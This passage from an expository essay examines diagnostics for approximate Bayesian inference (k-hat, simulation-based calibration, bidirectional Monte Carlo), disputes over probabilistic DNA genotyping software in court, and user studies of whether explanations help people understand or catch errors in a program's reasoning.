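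*Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (2019) gives a real example of a fit with a k-hat of 0.40 that was less accurate than one with 0.55. In the simulations in *To MCMC or not to MCMC*, k-hat had no clear relationship with prediction error, though higher values were associated with intervals that were too wide. *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) proposes checking the specific quantity the user cares about by starting many short Markov chains from the fitted distribution and measuring how far that quantity moves. A clear shift sets a minimum on the error, but no shift could mean either that the fit is good or that the chains barely moved.

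### Simulation-based calibration

Another approach is to test the program on problems with known answers. A single test is not enough, because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out, even a perfect 95% interval misses the truth 5% of the time. Talts and colleagues set out a repeated version in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018). It relies on the fact that posteriors, averaged over data simulated from the model, must equal the prior:

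Σ P(x) × P(z | x) = P(z)

In ASIA, 11.03% of simulated patients have an abnormal X-ray and a 48.9% posterior probability of lung cancer. The rest have a probability of 0.12%. The average over all patients is 5.5%, the same as the prior. A program that leaves out tuberculosis gives 53.3% after an abnormal X-ray, which raises the average to 6.0%. With enough simulated patients, a user can detect this difference from the prior without knowing the exact posterior.

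For a quantity that can take any value, the test uses ranks:

1. Draw a true value from the prior, say 2.1, and simulate data from it.
2. Run the program on the data and take three draws from its posterior, say 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4.
3. Count the draws below the true value. Here the rank is 2.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

If the program is right, the true value is like another draw from the same posterior, so each rank should occur about 250 times. The table also shows the expected counts for the mean-field fit when the correlation is 0.9.

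| Rank | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Mean-field fit | 363 | 137 | 137 | 363 |

The true value falls outside the range of the three draws 73% of the time instead of 50%, so the fit is overconfident. If its averages were too high or too low, the counts would be lopsided. Real tests take many more draws per repetition, which gives more detail.

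Simulation-based calibration easily detects the error in the four agreeing chains. When started from cancer, they give every patient an 84.8% probability of cancer, whatever the X-ray shows, but only 5.5% of simulated patients have it. However, a program that ignores the X-ray and always reports the prior of 5.5% passes the check. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) recommends also testing quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. In ASIA, checking patients with abnormal X-rays separately is enough to detect this program's error, because 48.9% of them have cancer.

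The test can also miss errors on unusual patients. Only one simulated patient in 4,800 has tuberculosis and a normal X-ray, the case that the points network gets badly wrong, so there is an 81% chance that 1,000 simulations include none. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by testing near the user's own data. The method draws true values from the fitted posterior instead of the prior, simulates further data, and checks whether the program recovers those values from the old and new data together. One of the paper's three case studies uses a neural network trained to do inference.

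Both versions require hundreds of runs or more. That takes little time with a trained network that produces results instantly, but a sampler that takes 94 minutes per case would need 65 days for 1,000 runs.

### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

When a program simulates a patient and then her X-ray result, that patient is an exact draw from the posterior given the result, obtained without running inference. In *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016) use this draw to bound a sampler's error.

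A forward run starts from the prior and moves towards the posterior in stages. A reverse run starts from the simulated patient and goes back to the prior. Each run produces an estimate of P(x), the total probability of the data, and on average their logarithms lie on either side of the truth:

average of ln(forward estimate) ≤ ln P(x) ≤ average of ln(reverse estimate)

The gap between the two averages is at least as large as the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the distribution of the forward run's final draws and the posterior. A small gap therefore guarantees a small error on average.

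The simplest version has no intermediate stages, so the forward draws come from the prior. When the X-ray is abnormal, each estimate is the probability of that result for the sampled patient, which is 0.98 with either disease and 0.05 with neither. The logarithms of these estimates average −2.80 over patients drawn from the prior and −1.28 over patients drawn from the posterior, while the true log probability of an abnormal X-ray is −2.20. The gap between the two averages is 1.52, so the prior is a poor approximation to the posterior. Adding intermediate stages would narrow this gap.

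This method could also reveal the error in the chains that agree with each other. Among simulated patients with an abnormal X-ray, 42% have neither disease, and reverse runs from those patients start in the region that the chains never visited.

The guarantee holds only for simulated data, because no exact posterior draw is available for real data. Grosse and colleagues therefore include a procedure for checking whether the tests on simulated data are relevant to a real dataset, and they built it into two probabilistic programming languages, Stan and WebPPL.

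### Warnings and reasons

All four checks can warn a doctor not to trust an answer, but none explains the answer. They also assume the model is correct. If the ASIA network contained the mistyped false-alarm rate, a good sampler would still pass every check, including simulation-based calibration, because the simulated patients would come from the same faulty table.

A non-specialist can use R-hat if the software prints it and she also asks where the chains started. K-hat is just as easy to read, but she needs to know that a passing value applies to the reweighted answer. The other two checks require someone who can simulate from the model and rerun the program many times, so she can only ask whether anyone has run them.

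### DNA mixtures in court

Jurors face a similar problem when a DNA sample contains material from several people. Two programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, use Markov chain Monte Carlo to consider which combinations of genetic profiles could have produced the sample. They report a likelihood ratio:

P(DNA data | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

The logarithm of this ratio is the weight of evidence described earlier. A ratio of a million favours the prosecution, and a ratio of one in a million favours the defence.

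Running the same program twice on the same data gives a rough estimate of the sampling error. Perlin, Dormer and colleagues (2014), in *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence*, measured a variation of 0.305 on the base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about two, across 101 pairs of TrueAllele runs. Several of these researchers worked for Cybergenetics, which makes the program.

*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a test of STRmix in which three laboratories analysed the same 265 profiles with identical input files. More than 92% of the likelihood ratios agreed to within a factor of ten. A tenfold difference hardly matters when the ratio is 10²⁰, but could matter a great deal when it is 50.

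Sometimes the sampler fails completely. Costa, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of parameter variation in the quantification of forensic genetic evidence*, ran STRmix on 154 mixtures from Portuguese police cases. It returned a likelihood ratio of zero, which rules the person out, for 17% of the two-person mixtures and 9% of the three-person ones. Some of these zeros occurred because the person had a genetic variant missing from the mixture, and others because the Markov chains failed to find the right combination of profiles.

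Results can differ much more between programs than between runs of the same program. In a US federal drug case, STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of the defendant not having contributed DNA, while TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population. Thompson (2023) argued in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions" and that the usual way of presenting them in court is misleading.

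The developers replied that the programs had used different data. According to Cybergenetics (2023), STRmix used only about 10% of the data and both programs were right. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who include developers of STRmix, wrote in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson* that the outputs become more similar when the inputs do. This is plausible, but it doesn't help a juror much, because someone chose those inputs and that choice made weak evidence look overwhelming. Rerunning either program or checking R-hat would not have revealed the effect of that choice.

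A 2024 comparison described by Butler and colleagues also found large disagreements, with 26% of 152 pairs of ratios differing by a factor of at least 10,000. The researchers said that most of the large differences would not have changed the conclusion about a person. But for one four-person mixture, TrueAllele's ratio was about ten million to one against a contributor and STRmix's was about a million to one in favour. The researchers compared the ratios at each location in the DNA and found that the programs treated missing genetic variants and "stutter", the small false peaks that appear beside real ones, differently. A breakdown by location gives an expert something specific to dispute, which a convergence check does not.

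### The source code dispute

In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division considered whether a defendant could inspect TrueAllele's source code. The program had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask found after a fatal shooting. His lawyers wanted the code to challenge the program's reliability before trial, but the trial judge refused because the code was a trade secret.

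The appeal judges reversed that decision, holding that a defendant who shows a particular need can see the code and related documents, such as bug reports, under an order that protects the company's secrets. A judge should consider whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how to protect the company's intellectual property, and anything else particular to the case. The appeal judges cited a review that had found the Forensic Statistical Tool, a program used in New York City, unreliable. They also cited coding errors in STRmix, whose discovery they attributed to the release of that program's code.

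STRmix's developers disputed the second example in a reply published two weeks later (STRmix, 2021). They said they supported Pickett's right to confront the witnesses against him and already let defence experts inspect their code under a confidentiality agreement. But they said that code review had found none of the 14 coding errors known by then, and that none of the errors had affected a conviction. Users or developers noticed three because the results looked odd, and found the other eleven by calculating intermediate results separately. In a motion that Cybergenetics publicised, prosecutors in the Pickett case asked the court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that it relied on incorrect information.

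If the developers' account is right, it is a reason to prefer programs that expose their intermediate numbers over programs that expose only their code. It does not show that code review is useless, since they count only three inspections, and code review was useful in the case of the Forensic Statistical Tool. They also admit that some of the errors were already in the code when it was inspected, so a review that finds no errors is weak evidence that a program is correct. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, still lists STRmix's proprietary code as a key concern.

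### What NIST concluded

In their December 2024 report, Butler and colleagues call probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for judging who contributed to a DNA mixture. They also conclude that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the ratio depends on the model, the laboratory's settings and the analyst's assumptions. The ratio does have an exact value for one model with fixed inputs, so repeated runs can show sampling error, but different models have no common exact value to be ranked against.

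NIST originally set out to assess how reliable these methods are in general. After public comments on the draft, Butler and colleagues decided this was not feasible. They say a method's fitness for a particular case has to be shown by tests on known samples of similar complexity, and that laboratories' published validation data are not detailed enough for outsiders to judge.

Such tests can check likelihood ratios much as simulation-based calibration checks posteriors. If the ratios are right, their average among people who did not contribute is 1, so at most one non-contributor in a million can have a ratio of a million or more. The three-laboratory study included 56,857 comparisons with known non-contributors. At most about 57 of these should reach a ratio of 1,000, so the study is large enough to check a claimed ratio of that size, but it is far too small to check a ratio of a million.

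## Tests of explanations with people

Convergence checks and repeated runs test only a program's answer. To learn whether the accompanying explanation helps a doctor, researchers have to give it to people and measure what they can then do.

### What a study can measure

The table lists five possible measures, with examples for an ASIA patient who has an abnormal X-ray.

| Measure | Example |
|---|---|
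| Stated understanding | "Did the explanation help you understand why lung cancer became more likely?" |
| Prediction | "What probability would the program give if a test confirmed tuberculosis?" |
| Error detection | "Is there a mistake in the network or the calculation and, if so, where?" |
| Decision quality | "Should this patient have a biopsy?", scored by the expected cost of the choice |
| Time | How long each answer took |

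Stated understanding is the easiest to measure, because the question has no right answer to work out in advance. But it can rise without the others improving, because people rate how easily they followed the text, and a wrong explanation can be as easy to follow as a right one. For example, the factor-argument method greatly understates the effect of an abnormal X-ray when nobody has tested for tuberculosis, so its text would call lung cancer "moderately" more likely instead of "strongly". Both versions are equally clear, so a reader has no reason to rate the wrong one lower.

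Alvarez-Melis and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which data scientists struggled to explain the concepts behind the output of SHAP and another interpretability tool, but still found the tools useful.

The other measures can also give conflicting results. A doctor can use a points card to predict a program's answer without noticing that an entry is wrong. If a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the probability of cancer is above 20%, a doctor who believes it is 30% and one who believes it is 70% will both order the biopsy, so a test of their decisions would not detect the difference in their beliefs. Researchers also need to record time, since people may do better with a long explanation only because they spend longer on the case.

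### An early test of explained updating

Elsaesser objected that paraphrasing a program's steps doesn't make them understandable, and he used a MYCIN rule as an example. The rule lists four conditions, and its conclusion is that there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that an organism belongs to a certain class. The 0.8 is the strength of the rule, not the resulting probability, so he argued that such explanations encourage people to ignore the prior. A similar rule for ASIA might be "If the X-ray is abnormal, there is strong evidence (.98) of lung cancer." A doctor could easily take this to mean that the probability of lung cancer is 98%.

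His own program described the whole update in words. It had 11 phrases for probabilities, from "highly improbable" to "almost certain", and five in each direction for the size of a change. He designed a prototype for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which assesses whether new chemicals cause cancer. After interviewing the agency's toxicologists, he concluded that the explanations were understandable and acceptable. But he called the testimony of potential users "the weakest of acceptability tests", and one of his published examples seems to support that view.

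In that example, the prior probability that a chemical causes cancer is "not quite even chance" (37% to 45% in his table), a positive test is "quite likely" (73% to 81%), and the posterior is "highly probable" (82% to 90%). By Bayes' rule, a posterior cannot exceed the prior divided by the probability of the evidence, which here is at most 0.45/0.73 = 62%. Unless "quite likely" means something other than the overall probability of a positive test, the conclusion is impossible, even though the explanation reads well.

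Elsaesser also ran an experiment with two groups of about 50 technical staff at the MITRE Corporation, where he worked. They answered seven problems of a kind that often leads people to neglect the prior, choosing which of five ranges contained the probability. One group's text included an explanation from the program, with nothing to draw attention to it. Most people in the other group chose the answer that ignored the prior, while the answers of those with explanations were noticeably closer to the correct range.

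The experiment tested people's answers, not just their opinions. However, the explanations in Elsaesser's paper state the posterior in words. If those in the experiment did too, a participant could have read "highly probable" and picked the top range without following the reasoning. A third group that saw only the final phrase would have shown how much the rest of the explanation contributed. Elsaesser acknowledged that the experiment measured understanding only indirectly.

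### Ratings of network explanations

For their 2024 study of factor arguments, Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 people from their professional network, mostly specialists in computing or engineering. Seven had never heard of Bayesian networks and only two were experienced users. The researchers dropped four people who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it, leaving 21.

Each participant saw two ASIA cases, with three explanations of each. The first described only the change in probability, for example that the probability of not having bronchitis had risen from 55.0% to 80.7%. The second used a method that Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues designed for clinicians in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness* (2020). It sorts the important findings into those that support the change and those that don't. The third used factor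 arguments, which trace the evidence along paths through the network.

| | Plain description | Kyrimi's method | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (out of 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped understanding (out of 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

Factor arguments scored significantly higher than both alternatives for understanding. They were not significantly easier to follow than the plain description, which is short and isn't meant to give reasons. The comparison with Kyrimi's method is therefore more informative, though some participants disliked that method because they couldn't see why it left out certain evidence. All three explanations came with screenshots of the network, but only the factor arguments added arrows to show the path of the evidence. Most participants found the visual aids very helpful, so the arrows may account for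 some of the higher scores.

The significance test treated the 41 votes as independent, but they came from only 21 people. Someone who likes step-by-step explanations will probably vote for them both times. In the extreme case where everyone voted the same way twice, about 14 of the 21 people would have preferred factor arguments. If people were choosing at random among the three options, a result at least that strong would occur about 0.2% of the time. That is about 100 times the published figure of 0.002%, but still small, so the preference is probably real.

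This result shows only a preference. The researchers did not ask participants to predict an answer or find an error, so the study can't show whether those who felt they understood ASIA's reasoning could do either.

Other studies of network explanations have also relied on ratings. Butz, Schulz and colleagues noted in *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (2021) that explaining a network's predictions to people such as physicians is not trivial. The same team's *Investigating the understandability of XAI methods for enhanced user experience* (2022) compared four kinds of explanation by asking people how well they felt they understood them. This suits a study of user experience, but it doesn't show whether the people who felt they understood actually did.

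*Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) reports a larger study of 124 people recruited through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Participants read an introduction to Bayesian networks, took a five-question quiz, and then saw a prediction about a car accident. In one case, the probability of severe damage to the car rose from 12.8% to 55.3%. They rated the prediction, then read and rated an explanation based on factor arguments. Most agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust.

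Babakov and colleagues conclude that explanations significantly improved understanding and trust, but their design can't show this. They asked people whether the prediction was clear and justified before showing the explanation, and whether the explanation was clear and helpful afterwards. Because no question was asked both times, they couldn't measure a change, and they had no comparison group without an explanation. They also analysed only 88 people, after removing 25 who had scored below four out of five on the quiz and 11 others for haste or poor-quality answers. This excluded many of the people who found networks most confusing, although the study was meant to represent the general public.

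The participants' comments are more informative than their ratings. Several noticed that the diagram showed final probabilities while the text described one step at a time, so they couldn't match the two. Others asked where the initial probabilities came from. Someone looking for a mistake would raise the same points, which suggests that ordinary users might find some errors if researchers gave them the chance.

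### Clinicians' reasons and practitioners' answers

Kyrimi and colleagues compared their explanations with what clinicians already thought. They gave 16 clinicians ten cases of traumatic injury, along with a network that predicts whether a patient will develop a blood-clotting disorder. Before seeing the network's output, each clinician ranked the available information by importance. In 71% of the 160 responses, the explanation included at least half of the findings the clinician considered significant, which was the study's criterion for similarity.

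The standard is generous. Extra findings carried no penalty, so a program that listed all the evidence would have scored close to 100%. The method also keeps lowering its threshold until it includes at least half of the evidence. Suppose a clinician names four findings and the explanation includes each with a probability of one half. At least two will match 69% of the time. If the clinician names three findings, at least two will match 50% of the time. The reported 71% may therefore be only a little better than chance. Kyrimi and colleagues tested the 71% against 50% and, as in the factor-argument study, had several responses from each person.

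The clinicians also rated their trust in the predictions and reported what they would do next. They saw explanations for half of the cases. These questions are closer to medical practice than a rating of clarity. However, the researchers had selected only cases that the network got right, so more trust was always appropriate, and the study could not show whether a good explanation would also make clinicians trust a bad prediction.

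It would also have been useful to ask readers for the average patient's risk, to check whether they took a percentage increase as relative or as percentage points. In one example, the probability of the disorder is 11%, which the explanation describes as a 14% increase over the average patient. The increase must be relative, from about 9.6% to 11%, because subtracting 14 percentage points would leave a negative probability. But when Sevilla and colleagues adapted the method, they used percentage points, describing the change from 55.0% to 80.7% as a 25.7% increase.

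Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten machine-learning practitioners questions about a model that sorted news articles into six categories, and scored their answers against a key written in advance. The practitioners used explanations based on weight of evidence, which separates the effect of the evidence from the prior. The questions included which features had contributed most to a prediction and why the model had ruled out other categories. The practitioners thought aloud as they worked, and sessions averaged 1.7 hours, including a tutorial of about 40 minutes.

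Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. They could still answer questions that depended on the priors, perhaps because the tool displayed the relevant probabilities. Their performance was better than their conceptual understanding, whereas the usual worry is the reverse. Two people gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

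People who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate answers. The tutorial may have helped, or careful people may both read more and answer better. The study had ten participants and no group using a different explanation, so it can identify sources of confusion but can't show that weight of evidence works better than an alternative.

### Finding planted errors

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested error detection directly in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, though with school mathematics instead of Bayesian networks. They analysed results from 125 undergraduates, each of whom checked ten written solutions in one of four formats. Nine solutions contained a planted error, such as a wrong calculation or a missing step, and one was correct. Students who thought a solution was wrong had to identify the faulty step.

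| Format | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text shown one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Pseudo-code (steps written like a program) | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram of the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on accuracy and error location, but the formats did not differ significantly in time. The paper gives the same overall test statistic for all three measures, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the percentages and the comparisons between pairs of formats are a better guide.

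The first column is hard to interpret because a student who marked every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any group's average. A format could raise the score by making students more suspicious, without helping them tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Each student saw only one correct solution, so there is little evidence about how often students reject correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say they kept the test short to prevent fatigue. Finding the faulty step is a better measure because a random guess among a solution's four to seven steps would be right at most a quarter of the time.

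The students' preferences didn't exactly match their performance. They gave the diagram the highest satisfaction ratings but found pseudo-code the most engaging. For studying mathematics they preferred the step-by-step text, even though they were least accurate with it among the three interactive formats. The differences in accuracy among the three were not significant, so this is only weak evidence that ratings can mislead.

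The task was also easier than checking a posterior. An undergraduate can solve a school problem herself and compare answers, but a doctor usually can't do the same with a Bayesian network. The errors were also all in the written solution. In approximate inference, the program that produced the answer may have a fault that doesn't appear in the explanation, even if the explanation itself has no errors.

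### An experiment on scrutability

A similar experiment could test whether people can find mistakes in approximate inference. The network should be small enough to solve exactly, so that the researchers know which answers are wrong. They could plant faults like these in ASIA:

| Fault | Location | Patient | Correct probability of lung cancer | Faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5% | Network | Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% | 79.0% |
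| No arrow from smoking to lung cancer | Network | Smoker, abnormal X-ray | 64.6% | 48.9% |
| Tuberculosis left out | Inference | Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% | 53.3% |
| Gibbs sampler that never visits patients with neither disease | Inference | Abnormal X-ray | 48.9% | 84.8% |

Participants need something to check the answers against. Only someone who knows the subject can spot a fault in the network, so the researchers could recruit doctors or give everyone a page of correct facts about the clinic. When the fault is in the inference, the network's tables are correct, and participants have to notice that the calculation doesn't follow from them.

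Each participant would see one of four kinds of output: the answer alone, factor arguments in words, a list of the most probable scenarios, or how many of 1,000 patients with the same findings would be of each type. The program must generate the explanation from the faulty inference run, because explaining the exact posterior instead would hide its faults.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check whether each fault changes each explanation. The mistyped false-alarm rate raises the strength of the argument from an abnormal X-ray and a negative tuberculosis test from 2.98 to 5.28. The factor-argument templates use "strongly" for both values, so the text would be the same and readers couldn't detect the error. In the patient counts for an abnormal X-ray, the mistyped rate reduces the number with neither disease from 424 to 69 per 1,000, which a radiologist might question, and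 the stuck sampler would reduce that number to zero.

Half of the cases should have no fault. The detection score would then be the share of faulty cases a participant flags minus the share of sound cases they flag, so flagging everything would score zero. Participants should also have to identify the fault, because a correct flag might be a guess.

Each participant would spend exactly three minutes on each case. Otherwise, a longer explanation might do better just because people spent more time looking at the network. A second experiment could vary the time, since an explanation that helps people in three minutes may not help them in 30 seconds.

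The same sessions could include the other measures. On sound cases, participants would predict how the answer would change if a test confirmed tuberculosis. On faulty cases, they would choose whether to treat the patient, with the benefits and harms of treatment set so that the faulty answer leads to the wrong choice. For example, if treatment is worthwhile only when the probability is above 60%, the mistyped rate and the stuck sampler both lead to unnecessary treatment, but leaving out tuberculosis makes no difference. Participants would rate the explanation before learning which cases were faulty, so researchers could compare how well people thought they understood with how many faults they found.

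Suppose one explanation raises the share of faults found from 50% to 70%. If each person judges one faulty case, a study would need about 93 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges eight faulty cases and eight sound ones, which takes 48 minutes, the study needs fewer people, but the analysis has to account for the correlation between each person's answers. About 28 people per group would be enough if that correlation is 0.2, but about 53 would be needed if it is 0.5, so researchers should estimate it in a pilot study.
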